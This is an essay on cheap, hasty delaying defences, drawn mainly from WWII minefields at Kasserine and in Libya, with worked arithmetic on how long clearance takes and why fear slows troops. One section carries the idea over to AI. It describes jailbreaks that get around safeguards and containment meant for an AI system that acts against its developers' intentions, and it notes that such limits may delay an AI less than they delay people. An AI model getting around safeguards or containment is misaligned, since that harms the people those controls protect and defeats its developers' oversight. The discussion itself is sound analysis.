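# Cheap, rushed defences that delay harm, and when the delay is useful

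## What a delaying defence is

A delaying defence is a barrier that slows an opponent but does not stop them for good. Its builders expect someone to get past it, but they build it because the hours or months of delay may be worth more to them than the resources spent on the barrier. Armies have long used felled trees, blown bridges and mined roads this way. Civilian security also relies on delay; for example, manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a burglar's tools. The same reasoning now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), since a determined person can get past some of the protections around current AI systems.

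In February 1943 German and Italian forces under Field Marshal Erwin Rommel broke through Kasserine Pass in Tunisia, but they had to give it up within days. By 22 February Rommel could see that Allied reinforcements were coming and that his offensive would fail. According to the official campaign history on ibiblio, Comando Supremo, the Italian high command, ordered the mobile forces back to their starting line and told them to obstruct their pursuers with demolitions. The Axis forces did not intend to hold the ground. Beck, Bortz and colleagues (1985), in *The Corps of Engineers*, the official history of the US Army's engineers in the war against Germany, write that the retreating troops hardly expected to win the ground back, and that they blew up bridges, blasted craters in the roads and strewed mines behind them.

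When the Allies counterattacked on 25 February, they found the pass empty, and only mines, booby traps and wrecked roads slowed their advance. Beck and colleagues quote a dispatch by General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander, on mines and demolitions "on such a scale as to suggest a new weapon in warfare". They put the number of mines in the thousands, while Warfare History Network, a popular history site, puts it above 43,000. The delay was useful to Rommel because he and Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander-in-chief in the Mediterranean, had agreed to move their armour quickly to Mareth, in southern Tunisia, and hit the British Eighth Army there before it was ready to attack.

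The mines were only part of the reason for the slow pursuit. According to the campaign history on ibiblio, the pursuit was also slow because Allied headquarters were rearranging their commanders in the middle of the battle and took more than a day to recognise that Rommel had given up. Beck and colleagues judged that rain damaged the roads more than the enemy did. It is therefore impossible to say how many hours of the delay the mines caused.

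### Delay, prevention and deterrence

A delaying defence slows an attack but doesn't stop it from eventually succeeding. Prevention makes the attack fail however long the attacker keeps trying. With deterrence, the opponent decides not to attack because of the likely losses or punishment.

The same minefield can serve any of these purposes. The U.S. Army field manual *Combined Arms Obstacle Integration* (1994) tells commanders to leave obstacles in plain view when they want to discourage an enemy from taking a particular route, and to make them less visible when they want the enemy to run into them. Leaving them in plain view is close to deterrence. A barrier built only for delay can also prevent the harm if help reaches the defender before the attacker gets through. It is still a delaying defence, because its builder expected that it would not hold on its own.

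### Cheap and rushed

"Cheap" compares the defender's effort in building a barrier with the opponent's effort in getting past it. On the night of 17 December 1942, near Nofilia in Libya, New Zealand troops tried to cut the road along which the Germans were retreating. About ten engineers, protected by an infantry company, laid 160 mines on and beside the road before dawn, according to NZETC's *Bardia to Enfidaville*, an official New Zealand history. That is little work for an obstacle that a whole column must deal with. A second party's mines did not arrive until 3.30 in the morning. Its engineers had time to lay only forty, and two of them died when a German booby trap went off in the road. The Germans had already gone, so those forty mines did not delay them.

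The Tunisian roads show why clearing mines can take much longer than laying them. Laying time depends on the number of mines, but clearing time depends on how many miles of road might contain one. If laying a mine takes *a* minutes and sweeping a mile of road takes *s* minutes, then *n* mines spread over *L* miles take the defender *n* × *a* minutes to lay and the pursuer at least *L* × *s* minutes to clear. As long as the pursuer can't tell which miles are empty, laying fewer mines doesn't reduce the time he spends sweeping. Beck and colleagues report that a few mines forced the engineers to sweep many miles of road, and that the engineers had to treat every antitank mine as booby-trapped although only a small percentage were. One American armoured engineer battalion spent nearly half its time in Tunisia on mine work, including laying its own mines.

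The cheapest barrier is a fake one, which the U.S. Army calls a phony obstacle. The Army's examples are a marked minefield with no mines and a shallow trench that looks like an antitank ditch.

"Rushed" refers to how the defender builds. Troops lay a hasty obstacle quickly with what is at hand, but they take time to plan and build a deliberate obstacle, usually with more material. The Army's manual uses these terms for the protective obstacles around a unit's own position. In the manual, hasty obstacles are temporary and soldiers can pick them up again, while deliberate ones belong to strongpoints and fixed sites. The distinction is just as useful for other kinds of barriers.

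Haste can ruin a defence. On the evening of 17 February 1943, two days before the main German attack on Kasserine Pass, an American engineer lieutenant named Edwin Dryden was ordered to lay a minefield in front of an infantry battalion. Nobody at the company headquarters knew where the mines should go. An officer there sent him down the road to meet someone who was supposedly waiting, but he found no one and came back two hours later. He began work after 3.30 in the morning with twelve untrained men, on ground that he had never seen in daylight and that was too rocky for their light tools. They left the mines unburied, in a strip about 100 metres long between a hill and an embankment. German engineers quickly cleared them from the road without coming under American fire. The U.S. Army, which uses the episode as a lesson (and misdates it to 1942), calls the minefield "virtually useless".

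The retreating Germans were also in a hurry, and in one respect this helped them. Armies normally lay antitank mines in staggered rows to a set pattern. Beck and colleagues give two reasons: a vehicle that misses the first row will probably hit a later one, and friendly troops can find the mines again. An army that does not expect to come back has no need to find its mines. The Germans scattered theirs wherever Allied vehicles were likely to go, on road shoulders, at junctions and turnouts, and at the crossings of dry riverbeds, so the pursuers had no pattern to work out.

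### The four effects of an obstacle

American doctrine distinguishes four effects that a commander may want from obstacles.

| Effect | What happens to the attacker | How the defender lays the obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt | The formation breaks up, the timetable slips, breaching equipment comes forward too early, and the attack arrives piecemeal | Across about half of the attacker's route, without great expense |
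| Turn | The attacker leaves one route for another that suits the defender | Anchored on impassable ground where the turn begins, with an easier way left open |
| Fix | The attacker slows down inside a chosen area | One behind another across the whole route, each looking easy to bypass or breach |
| Block | The attacker stops on that route | Across the whole route with no way round, in types that take more than one technique to breach |

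The block effect is the only one with which the commander intends to stop the attacker, and then only on one route. According to *Obstacle-Integration Principles*, a chapter of the same manual, it takes more resources than any other effect, and the Army reserves it for critical points on the battlefield. The fix effect is closest to a delaying defence because it gives the defenders time to destroy the attacker or move their own forces elsewhere. Its obstacles must not make the ground impenetrable, presumably because an attacker who sees no way through will go somewhere else without being delayed.

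According to the Army, obstacles produce all four effects in combination with the defenders' fire, and rarely matter much without it. Dryden's minefield fits that rule. Rommel's retreat seems to be an exception, since by 25 February no German force was left to fire on the engineers who cleared the pass. But fire is not the only way to slow clearance. Hiding mines over a wide area also works. At Dryden's site the Germans could see every mine, and all of them lay in one strip, while after Rommel's retreat the Allies had to search for hidden mines along miles of road. Rommel also needed less from his mines, because his force was leaving and wanted a head start, whereas Dryden's infantry had to hold their position.

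### Friction

A delaying defence adds friction on purpose. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used that word in *On War* (1832) for the many small difficulties, such as bad weather, tired men and garbled orders, that make simple things hard in a real war.

Tactical friction is time lost to physical work such as stopping, searching, clearing, queuing or taking another route. A breach, the work of opening a safe path through an obstacle, has several stages, and the defender can add friction at each one. In Tunisia the Germans buried some mines two or three deep and scattered bits of metal around others, so mine detector operators had to mark every scrap for investigation.

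Psychological friction is time lost to fear, uncertainty or second thoughts, and it can arise even where there is no obstacle. According to Beck and colleagues, one of the most effective German tricks was to bury a mine too deep for detectors to find. Scores of trucks would pass safely, deepening the ruts, until the mine exploded under a later truck on a road everyone thought was clear. After that, no clearance team could guarantee any road, however slowly it worked. In the National Library of New Zealand's *Hazardous Work*, a war correspondent at Nofilia in January 1943 listed what troops there no longer dared to touch: empty petrol drums, water cans, any piece of wire, and broken-down vehicles.

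Beck and colleagues judge from wartime reports that scattered mines and tricks of this sort delayed the Allied advance more than mines in a regular pattern could have, and they stress the "heavy psychological effect". They give no times for either method, and they don't establish how much of the delay came from fear rather than from digging up mines.

### How delay can reduce harm

Delay reduces harm only if, in the meantime, a response arrives, the target is strengthened, or the attacker's intent fades. Otherwise the same harm happens later. The fighting before the retreat from Kasserine, in which Rommel was the attacker and was short of time, offers examples.

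A response is action against the attacker, such as reinforcements, police or a counterattack. According to the campaign history on ibiblio, Rommel believed on 20 February that he had to break through at all costs before nightfall, because the Allies were building up so fast that he would otherwise lose the chance to exploit a success. He broke through that afternoon, but the defence of Kasserine and of Sbiba, a neighbouring pass, had given the American corps time to gather the strength that stopped him a few miles further on. Most of that delay came from armed men who stood and fought, so the episode is evidence for the value of time but provides little evidence about mines. A response can come only if the defender notices the attack, and whether it comes soon enough depends on the response time, which is the time between noticing the attack and acting effectively against it.

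Defenders can use a delay to strengthen the target, which does not require anyone to confront the attacker. After a German attack on Sbiba failed on 19 February, the Americans there spent the night laying mines and barbed wire in front of their line. In computing, if an intruder needs a week to exploit a flaw in a program, its maker may have fixed the flaw by then. This works even when nobody has detected the attack, as long as someone is making repairs anyway.

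Intent fades when the attacker no longer wants to go on or no longer finds it worthwhile. Someone acting on impulse may lose the impulse. Rommel's change of mind was more calculated. Mud, mountains, fog and tired units had made the offensive less promising each day, while the Eighth Army was approaching from the other side. Defenders can plan for a response or for repairs, but they can hardly plan for an attacker's change of mind, and a patient opponent with a fixed aim may carry on.

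A delaying defence can also give defenders time to prepare further delays. Papers Past's *Engineers' Great Work*, a press report from December 1942, described a German rearguard in Libya that fought less to save its fighting units than to give the engineers behind it time to lay mines.

### The same question for AI

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to keep people from misusing a system. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model produces, and ban the accounts of people who keep trying. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can look for a jailbreak, which is a wording or trick that gets around these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. Universal jailbreaks matter a great deal for delay because finding one may take weeks, but once the finder publishes it, others can use it without having to search.

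Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves) anyone can download. After release, the developer cannot monitor how people use their copies, or patch or withdraw those copies. Safeguards inside such a model may still delay a misuser, but the developer cannot use that time to improve the misuser's copy, so any response or strengthening has to happen outside it.

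Containment, by contrast, guards against the AI system itself. It limits what the system can reach or do, for example by isolating its test environment or blocking internet access, in case the system acts against its developers' intentions. Developers would need such limits less if they could reliably tell whether a model's aims match their own, a property called alignment. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says researchers are unlikely to understand alignment adequately in time.

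Quick, inexpensive measures of these kinds are useful if the delay gives someone time to prevent or reduce the harm. A filter that holds up a capable misuser for a week does some good if the developer notices the attempts and closes the account, or if the people at risk are better protected by the end of the week. Otherwise it only postpones the harm. Containment measures may also cause less delay for an AI system than for people. Much of the delay on the Tunisian roads came from soldiers having to work slowly by hand and being afraid of being blown up, and it is far from obvious that either would slow an AI system.

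## How a minefield costs an attacker time

Much of the harm a minefield does to an attacker is lost time. *Breaching the Devil's Garden* (Schneck, 2005) is a U.S. Army study of how the British Eighth Army got through the minefields at El Alamein, Egypt, in October 1942. It puts the Eighth Army's tank losses that year at 1,123, including 884 to gunfire and 188 to mines. A minefield delays a column because getting through takes a series of jobs, and few of them can start until the one before is finished.

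### The stages of a breach

A column usually discovers a minefield by losing a vehicle or by seeing signs such as a wire fence, freshly dug earth or a mine uncovered by the wind. To avoid losing tanks, the Eighth Army sent old trucks ahead in reverse, pushing spiked concrete rollers. Each truck could find one mine, and in a demonstration the explosion threw the rollers back onto the truck and smashed its chassis. Nobody can tell from an explosion how far the field extends or whether the vehicles behind are already inside it.

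The column then halts and sends for its engineers, whom the British call sappers. They have to find both edges of the field, because the lane must run all the way through. Under the Eighth Army's drill, an officer and four men did this on foot, at night, by compass. They unreeled white tape behind them, felt for trip wires with the backs of their hands, and planted a blue lamp at each edge. When they found an S-mine, a German anti-personnel mine that jumps into the air before it explodes, one of them pushed a nail into the fuze to make it safe.

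If defenders are watching the field, the attackers have to deal with them before anyone can clear mines. The Eighth Army sent infantry through first, behind an artillery barrage, to seize ground on the far side. According to Engineer (2014), a professional bulletin of the U.S. Army's engineers, American units fire on the defenders, blind them with smoke and take control of the obstacle before removing it. The assault force waits until engineers have cleared the lane, checked it for missed mines and marked it, and other troops hold the far side. Engineer also lists mistakes units made in training: they used smoke too early or too late, sent breaching troops forward before suppressing the defenders, and drove into unmarked lanes.

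Clearing a lane eight yards (7.3 metres) wide took about 60 men. Schneck describes three men walking abreast with electronic detectors, each sweeping a strip four and a half feet wide and handing over to a fresh operator every fifteen minutes. Wherever a detector sounded, an assistant put down a metal cone. Two sappers followed 45 metres behind and probed at each cone with a bayonet. They usually found scrap metal or shrapnel. If they found a mine, another man lay flat, scraped the sand away with his hands, disarmed the mine and carried it aside. The party then fenced the lane and hung lamps along it that only their own side could see.

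In rehearsals, with detectors and no enemy fire, clearing a lane went at about 120 metres an hour. Without detectors it could take twice as long. A later Eighth Army pamphlet gave a faster rate for a lane twice as wide, 400 yards in two hours (about 180 metres an hour), but even that was slower than the rate assumed in the plan for El Alamein.

When the lane is open, the column still has to get through it. Military police held vehicles about 500 metres back and called them forward in turn. An eight-yard lane was too narrow for tanks to pass each other, and recovery crews were far behind, so one broken-down vehicle could block it. A New Zealand division had about 3,000 vehicles to move in December 1942. If they entered a single lane at an assumed rate of one every 15 seconds, the last would enter twelve and a half hours after the first.

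An attacker may also fail to use a lane after clearing it. On 27 July 1942 South African engineers opened a gap in a minefield for a British attack, but the commander of the armour thought it was too narrow and kept his tanks back. The infantry had already gone on, and Rommel's tanks caught them without support. Rommel claimed a thousand prisoners.

### What makes the work longer

Density is the number of mines per metre of front, counted through the whole depth of the field. The average number of mines in a lane is the density times the lane's width in metres, however deep the field is. The Eighth Army's first lane would contain about seven mines at a density of one per metre, and about fifteen at two per metre. The number matters because the time needed to lift the mines set the pace of the whole drill.

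Density also determines whether a driver can risk skipping the drill. Schneck estimates that a tank crossing the first row of a typical German minefield had about a 30 per cent chance of hitting a mine. If every row is equally dangerous and the rows are independent, the chance of hitting at least one mine in *n* rows is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or 76 per cent for four rows and 88 per cent for six.

A deeper minefield takes longer to search, even where there are no mines. The Germans assembled larger fields from blocks of mines called panels. One panel was about 24 metres deep and would take twelve minutes at the rehearsal rate. *Laying of Enemy Large Protective Minefields* (1943), an article in the U.S. War Department periodical *Tactical and Technical Trends*, describes belts that were usually about 200 yards deep between their wire fences and sometimes 800. At that rate, 200 yards takes an hour and a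 half and 800 yards takes six hours, or twelve hours by hand. The Eighth Army's rule was to breach only at night, so a deep enough field could leave the column stuck in the lane at dawn.

An anti-handling device sets off a mine when someone tries to lift it, so sappers have to feel around and under every mine in case it has one. *High Tide in Tripolitania*, a chapter of the official history *New Zealand Engineers, Middle East*, describes how retreating Germans dug about two hundred petrol drums into an airfield at Bir el Merduma in Libya and fixed mines to many of them. The engineers dug each drum loose, disconnected any wires and pulled it away on a fifty-foot rope, and only one exploded. They also used the rope on a loose wire that was attached to an old tin of bully beef.

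Smaller mines also slow an attacker, because searchers have to prod the ground more closely. According to Schneck, finding a Tellermine, the standard German antitank mine, takes about 16 prods per square metre. Finding a 75-millimetre-wide anti-personnel mine that the Germans introduced later in the war takes about 144.

Machines did not solve the problem in 1942. The Eighth Army's Scorpion tank beat the ground with chains to set off mines, but its engine overheated after about two hundred yards, and most minefields were deeper than that. At Nofilia in Libya, a party with four Scorpions and some fifty men took a day and a half to check an area of 200 by 70 yards. A New Zealand engineer officer reckoned that a party with three detectors could have done it in four to five hours. By November the Germans were laying mines in linked pairs, so that a roller or flail that set off one mine would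 also set off the other under the vehicle. Schneck thinks they devised this to counter the Scorpion, within weeks of first meeting it.

Covering fire, which the defenders aim at the obstacle, adds more delay than any of these. Tactical and Technical Trends' *Minefields in North Africa* (1943), which summarises British experience, warns that sappers cannot use detectors under shellfire or aimed small-arms fire, and that they need smoke to clear mines by day. Schneck writes that under serious resistance the rate of clearance could become "incalculably small". Fire also adds stages to the breach, since a column that is not under fire can leave out the barrage, the smoke and the infantry assault. Even so, an attacker who does everything properly will probably get through. Brannon, a U.S. Army captain who reviewed breaching in more than 100 battles at the Army's desert training centre, found that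 units succeeded when they applied the doctrine correctly and failed when they did not. Training battles lack the danger of real ones, and Brannon was writing in support of the doctrine, but his finding fits the idea that even a defended minefield only delays an attacker.

Re-laying mines undoes the attacker's clearance work. Near El Agheila, in Libya, a British truck hit a mine beside a road crater, and the survivors jumped out among S-mines and died. A patrol that came for the bodies was shot at, took cover in the crater and lost six men to mines there. By the time a second patrol tried, the Germans had fixed more S-mines to the bodies. Thirty-six men reportedly died at that spot. Re-laying by hand works only while the defender is close by. *The Origins of Military Mines* (Schneck, 1998) traces how aircraft, helicopters, guns and rockets came to scatter mines from a distance. A modern defender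 can therefore close a lane again without sending anyone near it.

### Hasty and deliberate fields

The German Army had standard patterns for both hasty and deliberate minefields. Lone Sentry, a website that reproduces wartime documents, has an American account that lists the measurements. Soldiers paced out the distances, so real fields varied.

| | Hasty field | Deliberate field |
|---|---|---|
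| Size of one panel | About 80 by 80 feet | About 80 by 105 feet |
| Mines in a panel | 12 | 24 |
| Density | One every 2 metres of front | One every metre, or two per metre in a closer version |
| Burial | Often left on the surface until there was time to bury them | Buried |

A sapper clearing a lane of a given width through a hasty field therefore has about half as many mines to lift. If the mines are on the surface, he can also see them by day, as the German engineers could at Kasserine. Surface mines had to be about twice as far apart as buried ones, so defenders could not easily make up for the exposure by laying them more densely.

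Building a large deliberate field took much longer and involved more than mines. The Germans started with one continuous belt along the whole front, and tanks guarded the unfinished stretches. They put wire on both sides, covered the area with machine guns and antitank guns, and added another belt in front. Later they scattered small fields and false gaps up to 800 yards farther forward. They also laid belts from front to rear, so that an attacker who broke in at one point could not easily spread sideways. They mapped minefields at a scale of 1:2,500, because a different unit might later have to lift the mines.

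Engineers in a hurry also leave traces that help the attacker find their mines. Tactical and Technical Trends' *Enemy Engineer Delaying Tactics* (1943), a report on the Eighth Army's advance from Benghazi to Tripoli, treats concealment as a major factor in how much delay a mine caused. British sappers spotted many hundreds of mines from the disturbed earth and lifted them without using detectors. An American observer with the Eighth Army estimated that a trained man could find 70 per cent of mines this way, most easily if he arrived within two days and before it rained. Haste can also make the layout predictable. For ten kilometres south of Agedabia, the Germans put a road block at every kilometre stone, so any sapper who noticed the pattern had a good idea of where to look.

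### The cost of laying and the cost of clearing

Laying mines does not always take much less work than clearing them. The table compares several jobs from Libya in 1941–43. The counts of mines and days come from the New Zealand official histories, *Tactical and Technical Trends* and Schneck. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes 270 engineers in a company and 60 in a section.

| Work | Engineers | Mines | Time | Mines per engineer per day or night |
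|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laying on and beside the road near Nofilia | About 10 | 160 | One night | 16 |
| Laying around a brigade's position near the coast road | Up to a company | 900 | One night | 3 or more |
| Clearing dense fields in Cyrenaica, eastern Libya | Three companies | 70,000 | 25 days | 3.5 |
| Clearing an airfield at Merduma | Two sections | 625 | 2 days | 2.6 |
| Sweeping 25 km of road near El Agheila | Five sections | About 250 | One day | 0.8 |
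| Sweeping 60 km of road near Derna | 10 | 18 | 10 days | 0.2 |

In the dense fields, an engineer could lift about as many mines in a day as each man in the slower of the two laying parties laid in a night. At the faster party's rate, lifting took about five times as much labour as laying. Near Derna, sappers spent a hundred man-days clearing eighteen mines. One man working at the faster rate could have laid them in little more than a night, so clearing them took roughly ninety times as much labour as laying them. The defender gains most by spreading a few mines over a long stretch of road, as the formula for the Tunisian roads also suggests.

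These ratios somewhat overstate the defender's advantage because they leave out the infantry company that guarded the ten men at Nofilia, the trucks that carried the mines, and the time a laying party would need to travel along 60 kilometres of road. But they also leave out casualties among the men clearing the mines. Clearing the 70,000 mines killed 16 men and wounded 13, although no enemy was present.

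The labour needed to clear mines is also not a measure of how long they delay an army. Derna lies between Tobruk and Benghazi, which the Eighth Army took on 13 and 20 November 1942, so the army did not wait ten days for ten men to finish clearing the road. Troops who urgently need to move will accept some losses on a partly cleared road or take another route.

Ploughing was sometimes an easier way to deny ground than laying mines. German engineers ploughed up one airfield on a salt flat, and because the British reached it in the rainy season, the furrows alone kept aircraft off it for fourteen days. By contrast, two sections of sappers removed the 625 mines at Merduma in two days.

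### From Benghazi to Tripoli

The Eighth Army entered Tripoli on 23 January 1943, about nine weeks after it took Benghazi. The Germans ahead of it blew up bridges and culverts, and cratered the road where soft sand, salt marsh or steep rock made it hard for vehicles to go around. They put S-mines in the loose earth at the lip of each crater and antitank mines up to 50 yards to either side, where a driver would probably try to pass. Tactical and Technical Trends reported that mines and booby traps greatly increased the delay from demolitions. They slowed the whole advance even though most of the obstacles were not covered by fire.

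That conclusion seems to contradict what the British had written before the campaign. A report on desert operations, which Schneck reproduces, said that minefields without covering fire and patrols "will only cause the enemy slight inconvenience and delay", and that small dispersed minefields were useless. General Walther Nehring, who had commanded the German armoured corps in Africa, later wrote that an attacker could get through undefended mines with little loss of time.

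The contradiction is smaller than it looks because the earlier report and Nehring were both concerned with an army that holds a position, as Dryden's infantry had to, while the Germans in Libya wanted only a head start, as they did later at Kasserine. On a long road, they could cause the same delay again at the next culvert. The American observer reported that nobody had found a way to clear a road and its verges quickly and completely enough to keep contact with a retreating enemy.

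How much time the Eighth Army lost is harder to establish. Schneck puts its average clearance during the pursuit at 20 kilometres of road a day, with the loss of 170 sappers, and compares this with the marching speed of Napoleon's infantry. The Times correspondent whose dispatch appears in Papers Past wrote that sappers could clear twice that, 25 miles (40 kilometres) a day, and had let the army keep up with Rommel with "unabated momentum". He was writing for a wartime public and describing what was possible, so his figure may reflect a good day. The sappers also improved with practice. South African engineers using bulldozers filled four craters on each of their first two days, then twelve, thirteen and twenty on the next three.

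Supply held the army up as well. By the end of December the Germans had fallen back to Buerat, and the Eighth Army halted in front of them for more than two weeks because it was hauling petrol and food by road from Tobruk. When an army cannot move for lack of petrol, clearing mines from the road ahead does not delay it further. During this halt and the one before it, New Zealand engineers cleared the 30-mile road from Nofilia to Sultan, lifting over 600 mines, and Time's *On the Tripoli Road* reported that sappers made a ploughed and mined airfield usable in four days. But the two causes of delay were partly linked, because the supply trucks used the mined roads. At one point mining had cut the New Zealand division off by road from the rest of the army. German demolitions had also kept ships of any size from unloading at Benghazi until 5 December.

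The delay is easier to see in the final advance, because the New Zealanders set out on 15 January with supplies for about ten days and could not choose to wait. The next day they met no opposition but had to stop for minefields that turned out to be mostly dummies. They then came to Beni Ulid, an oasis in a canyon 150 feet deep, where the Germans had cratered and mined the one narrow road. According to New Zealand Engineers, Middle East, the oasis was reported clear of the enemy at midday on 18 January. Nearly every sapper in the division worked on the roads there, and they opened the way shortly before dark on 19 January. The obstacle held for more than a day with no Germans defending it, although part of the division was still driving towards it for some of that time, and the craters caused the delay along with the mines. Supplies were running so low that the division might have had to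 turn back if the engineers had failed.

### A mined road of forty kilometres

Suppose a column can drive along a 40 km road in 2 hours when there are no mines. The enemy then mines ten short stretches, each of which takes 2 hours to clear. The column doesn't know where the mines are, so sappers sweep the whole road on foot at 3 km/h, and the vehicles follow them.

| | Hours |
|---|---|
| Sweeping 40 km at 3 km/h | 13.3 |
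| Clearing ten mined points at 2 hours each | 20 |
| Total | 33.3 |
| The same road without mines | 2 |
| Added by the mines | 31.3 |

Clearing mines takes 20 of the 31.3 added hours. The other 11.3 come from moving at a sweeper's pace instead of a driver's, over ground that is nearly all free of mines. At this rate, a column working around the clock would cover about 29 km a day, which is between Schneck's average and the correspondent's figure.

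If the defender mined five points instead of ten, the total would fall to 23.3 hours, so halving the mines would remove less than a third of the delay. If the column had a map of all ten points, it could drive between them and finish in 22 hours. If there were no mines but the column believed a rumour of them, it would still need 13.3 hours.

The attacker can also save time by using more engineers. The Eighth Army's parties leapfrogged, with some clearing one obstacle while others moved on to the next. If a fresh team took over each mined point and the sweepers could get past it on foot, most of the clearing would happen during the sweep. Even with a mined point at the end of the road, the journey would take about 15 hours instead of 33. The defender's ten mined points would then add only about 2 hours to the time needed for the sweep.

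## Fear, uncertainty and second thoughts

On the forty-kilometre road, a rumour of mines would have delayed the column by about eleven hours even if the enemy had laid none. This kind of delay depends on what people believe about the ground ahead, and armies have found cheap ways to influence those beliefs.

### Nuisance and phony minefields

A nuisance minefield, with or without covering fire, is meant to delay and disorganise an enemy who wants to use a route or an area. This is roughly the definition in a 1952 U.S. Army training circular quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Mine Warfare in Korea*. The circular told engineers to use every type of mine along with booby traps, and preferably to scatter them, as the Germans had done in Tunisia. According to the circular, demoralisation, confusion and fear would quickly follow. Such minefields also endanger the side that lays them. A 1950 Army manual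 allowed them only on ground that the army was about to abandon, or for units that could bear the losses when they returned.

Nuisance mines work mainly by affecting morale, according to the U.S. Army monograph *Goalie Without a Mask?* (Mahoney, 1996). When soldiers find danger in places that seemed safe, they become too cautious everywhere. In Italy during the Second World War, the Germans put a few mines at fords in the dry summer. Winter rain then swelled the streams and hid the mines. Troops who could have crossed in minutes had to stop for a long clearance at every stream, including those without mines. Mahoney doesn't say how many fords had mines or how many hours the Allies lost.

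The Soviet army drew a similar lesson from its war with Finland in 1939. Even a poorly prepared minefield delayed troops, because they feared anti-personnel mines, but only a very dense one was an effective barrier.

A phony minefield contains no mines, but it should be easy to notice and look real so that the enemy wastes time and breaching equipment on it. *The Psychological Effects of Anti-Personnel Landmines* (Kolasinski, 1999), a U.S. Military Academy report, cites Army doctrine that phony fields work best against troops who have already suffered from real mines. If the defender uses phony fields too often, the enemy stops taking minefields seriously. Mahoney points out that this can also help the defender, because a complacent enemy loses more men and vehicles in a real one.

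### When to search and when to take the risk

Suppose a column reaches a stretch of road that may contain a mine. Let *p* be the chance of a mine as the column's commander judges it, and *c* the hours needed to search the stretch. Let *L* be the hours lost if a vehicle hits a mine, beyond the time it would have taken to find and lift it. Driving on costs *p* × *L* hours on average, and searching costs *c* hours. The commander should search when

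*p* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / *L*.

If hitting a mine causes a 6-hour delay and searching a stretch of road takes 1 hour, it is worth searching every stretch when more than one in six is mined and the commander can't tell which. The table applies these numbers to a road of sixty stretches.

| Stretches with a mine | Hours lost by searching everything | Hours lost by driving on |
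|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 60 | 120 |

Once the column searches everything, an eleventh mine adds only the time needed to lift it, so the defender does better to mine another road. The table also distinguishes delay caused by misjudgement from delay caused by sensible caution. With five mined stretches, a well-informed column would drive on and lose 30 hours, while a column that searches out of exaggerated fear loses 30 hours more.

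The calculation measures everything in hours, and a commander may reasonably value a soldier's leg at far more than six hours. If he values it at sixty, searching is worthwhile if more than one stretch in sixty has a mine. A commander who seems too fearful may therefore be placing a high value on his soldiers.

An infantry officer who had served in Somalia told Kolasinski that mines might actually be in 10 per cent of an area but could be anywhere in it. If the chance of a mine is one in ten, an hour's search is worthwhile only if hitting a mine would be worse than a ten-hour delay. For peacekeepers, it easily would be. They seldom have a tight timetable, and one soldier said that the number of American casualties was the only real standard of success. Troops in the middle of an attack may do better to drive on, because an hour's halt can lose them the battle.

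People also misjudge *p* itself. Kolasinski summarises a 1986 article on naval mines by Greer and Bartholomew, which argued that decision makers exaggerate the likelihood of the most serious outcomes. When they can't find out how dangerous a minefield is, they class it as either acceptable or unacceptable, usually unacceptable. *The Psychology of Mine Warfare* (2025), on a specialist website, describes the same tendency to press on recklessly or stop entirely. It says doubt caused most of the economic damage from mines in the Black Sea, including delayed grain exports and higher insurance rates.

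### How the effect wears off

Searching a minefield also shows how dangerous it is. Suppose a column comes to a marked field and its commander is 90 per cent sure that it is real. Half the stretches in a real field contain a mine, and none in a phony one do. After *n* stretches without a mine, the chance that the field is real is

0.9 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1),

and the chance of a mine in the next stretch is half of that. It starts at 45 per cent. After four clean stretches it is 18 per cent, which is still just above one in six, and after five it is 11 per cent. The column then stops searching, having lost five hours to a field with nothing in it.

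If the search had found a single mine, the column would have known that the field was real and kept searching to the far side. One live mine near the edge of a dummy field can therefore cause more delay than all the dummies. The mines that the Germans buried too deep for detectors in Tunisia had a related effect, because a search that found nothing no longer proved that a road was clear.

Troops who avoid ground they suspect is mined don't find out whether it is, so a mistaken belief can last for a whole deployment. Some of the peacekeepers in Kolasinski's survey stopped going into certain areas, and probably stayed out of some that had no mines. The officer from Somalia reckoned that a force keeping to paved roads reached about 1 per cent of the ground it should have covered.

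Training reduces *c*. If it cuts a search from an hour to twenty minutes, the threshold falls from one in six to one in eighteen, so well-trained troops should search more often than untrained ones. They still lose less time, since searching all sixty stretches takes them 20 hours instead of 60. Several of the soldiers Kolasinski surveyed said training also reduced fear, but others said learning about mines made them more anxious.

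Fear also fades with familiarity. An engineer officer in Vietnam remembered that the soldiers at the front of a company were alert while the rest were bored. Soldiers often became careful again after a mine killed or injured someone in their unit, but for some this caution wore off too.

An attacker can also decide to accept the losses, which reduces *L*. In the example, if a commander considers a mine strike less harmful than an hour's delay, no number of mines will make him search. According to Human Rights Watch, Chinese mass attacks broke through American minefields at the start of 1951. It quotes the historian of an American engineer unit, who wrote that the Chinese cleared minefields by "sending men ahead to be sacrificed". He may have exaggerated, because he was describing an enemy who had just beaten his own side. But *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines* (Roy and Friesen,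 1999), a Canadian defence study, similarly concluded that such mines mattered relatively little against a determined effort to overcome them.

Soldiers in a mass attack may be as frightened as anyone else, but Captain Kevin Gullick, one of the Army engineers whom Kolasinski consulted, said that a man with a pistol to his head is far more likely to walk through a minefield. The mines then kill soldiers more than they delay the army. Gullick also expected troops under heavy shelling to leave an area regardless of mines, and troops under light fire to breach a minefield carefully. Covering fire slows mine clearing, but if it is heavy enough, it can make attackers abandon the caution that would have delayed them.

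### What the evidence from soldiers is worth

In the Korean War, mines killed 305 of the 18,498 American soldiers who died in action, or 1.6 per cent, and wounded 2,401 of 72,343, or 3.3 per cent. Human Rights Watch suggests that these figures, from the Army Surgeon General, may be too low because they may leave out some casualties from fragments. Even if the true numbers were twice as high, mines would have caused a small part of the Army's losses.

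Herbert Smith, an Army analyst who in 1972 wrote a history of mine warfare in Korea, argued that casualty counts understate the effect of mines. He pointed to delayed operations, disrupted plans, missed objectives and a psychological effect that was hard to record statistically. Roy and Friesen also write that casualties were not always crucial in judging the impact of mines, and that psychological effects are hard to quantify.

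This claim rests mostly on testimony. It may well be true, but low casualties can't confirm it, because casualties would also be low if mines had hardly mattered. To test it, someone would have to compare how fast similar units moved with and without the threat of mines.

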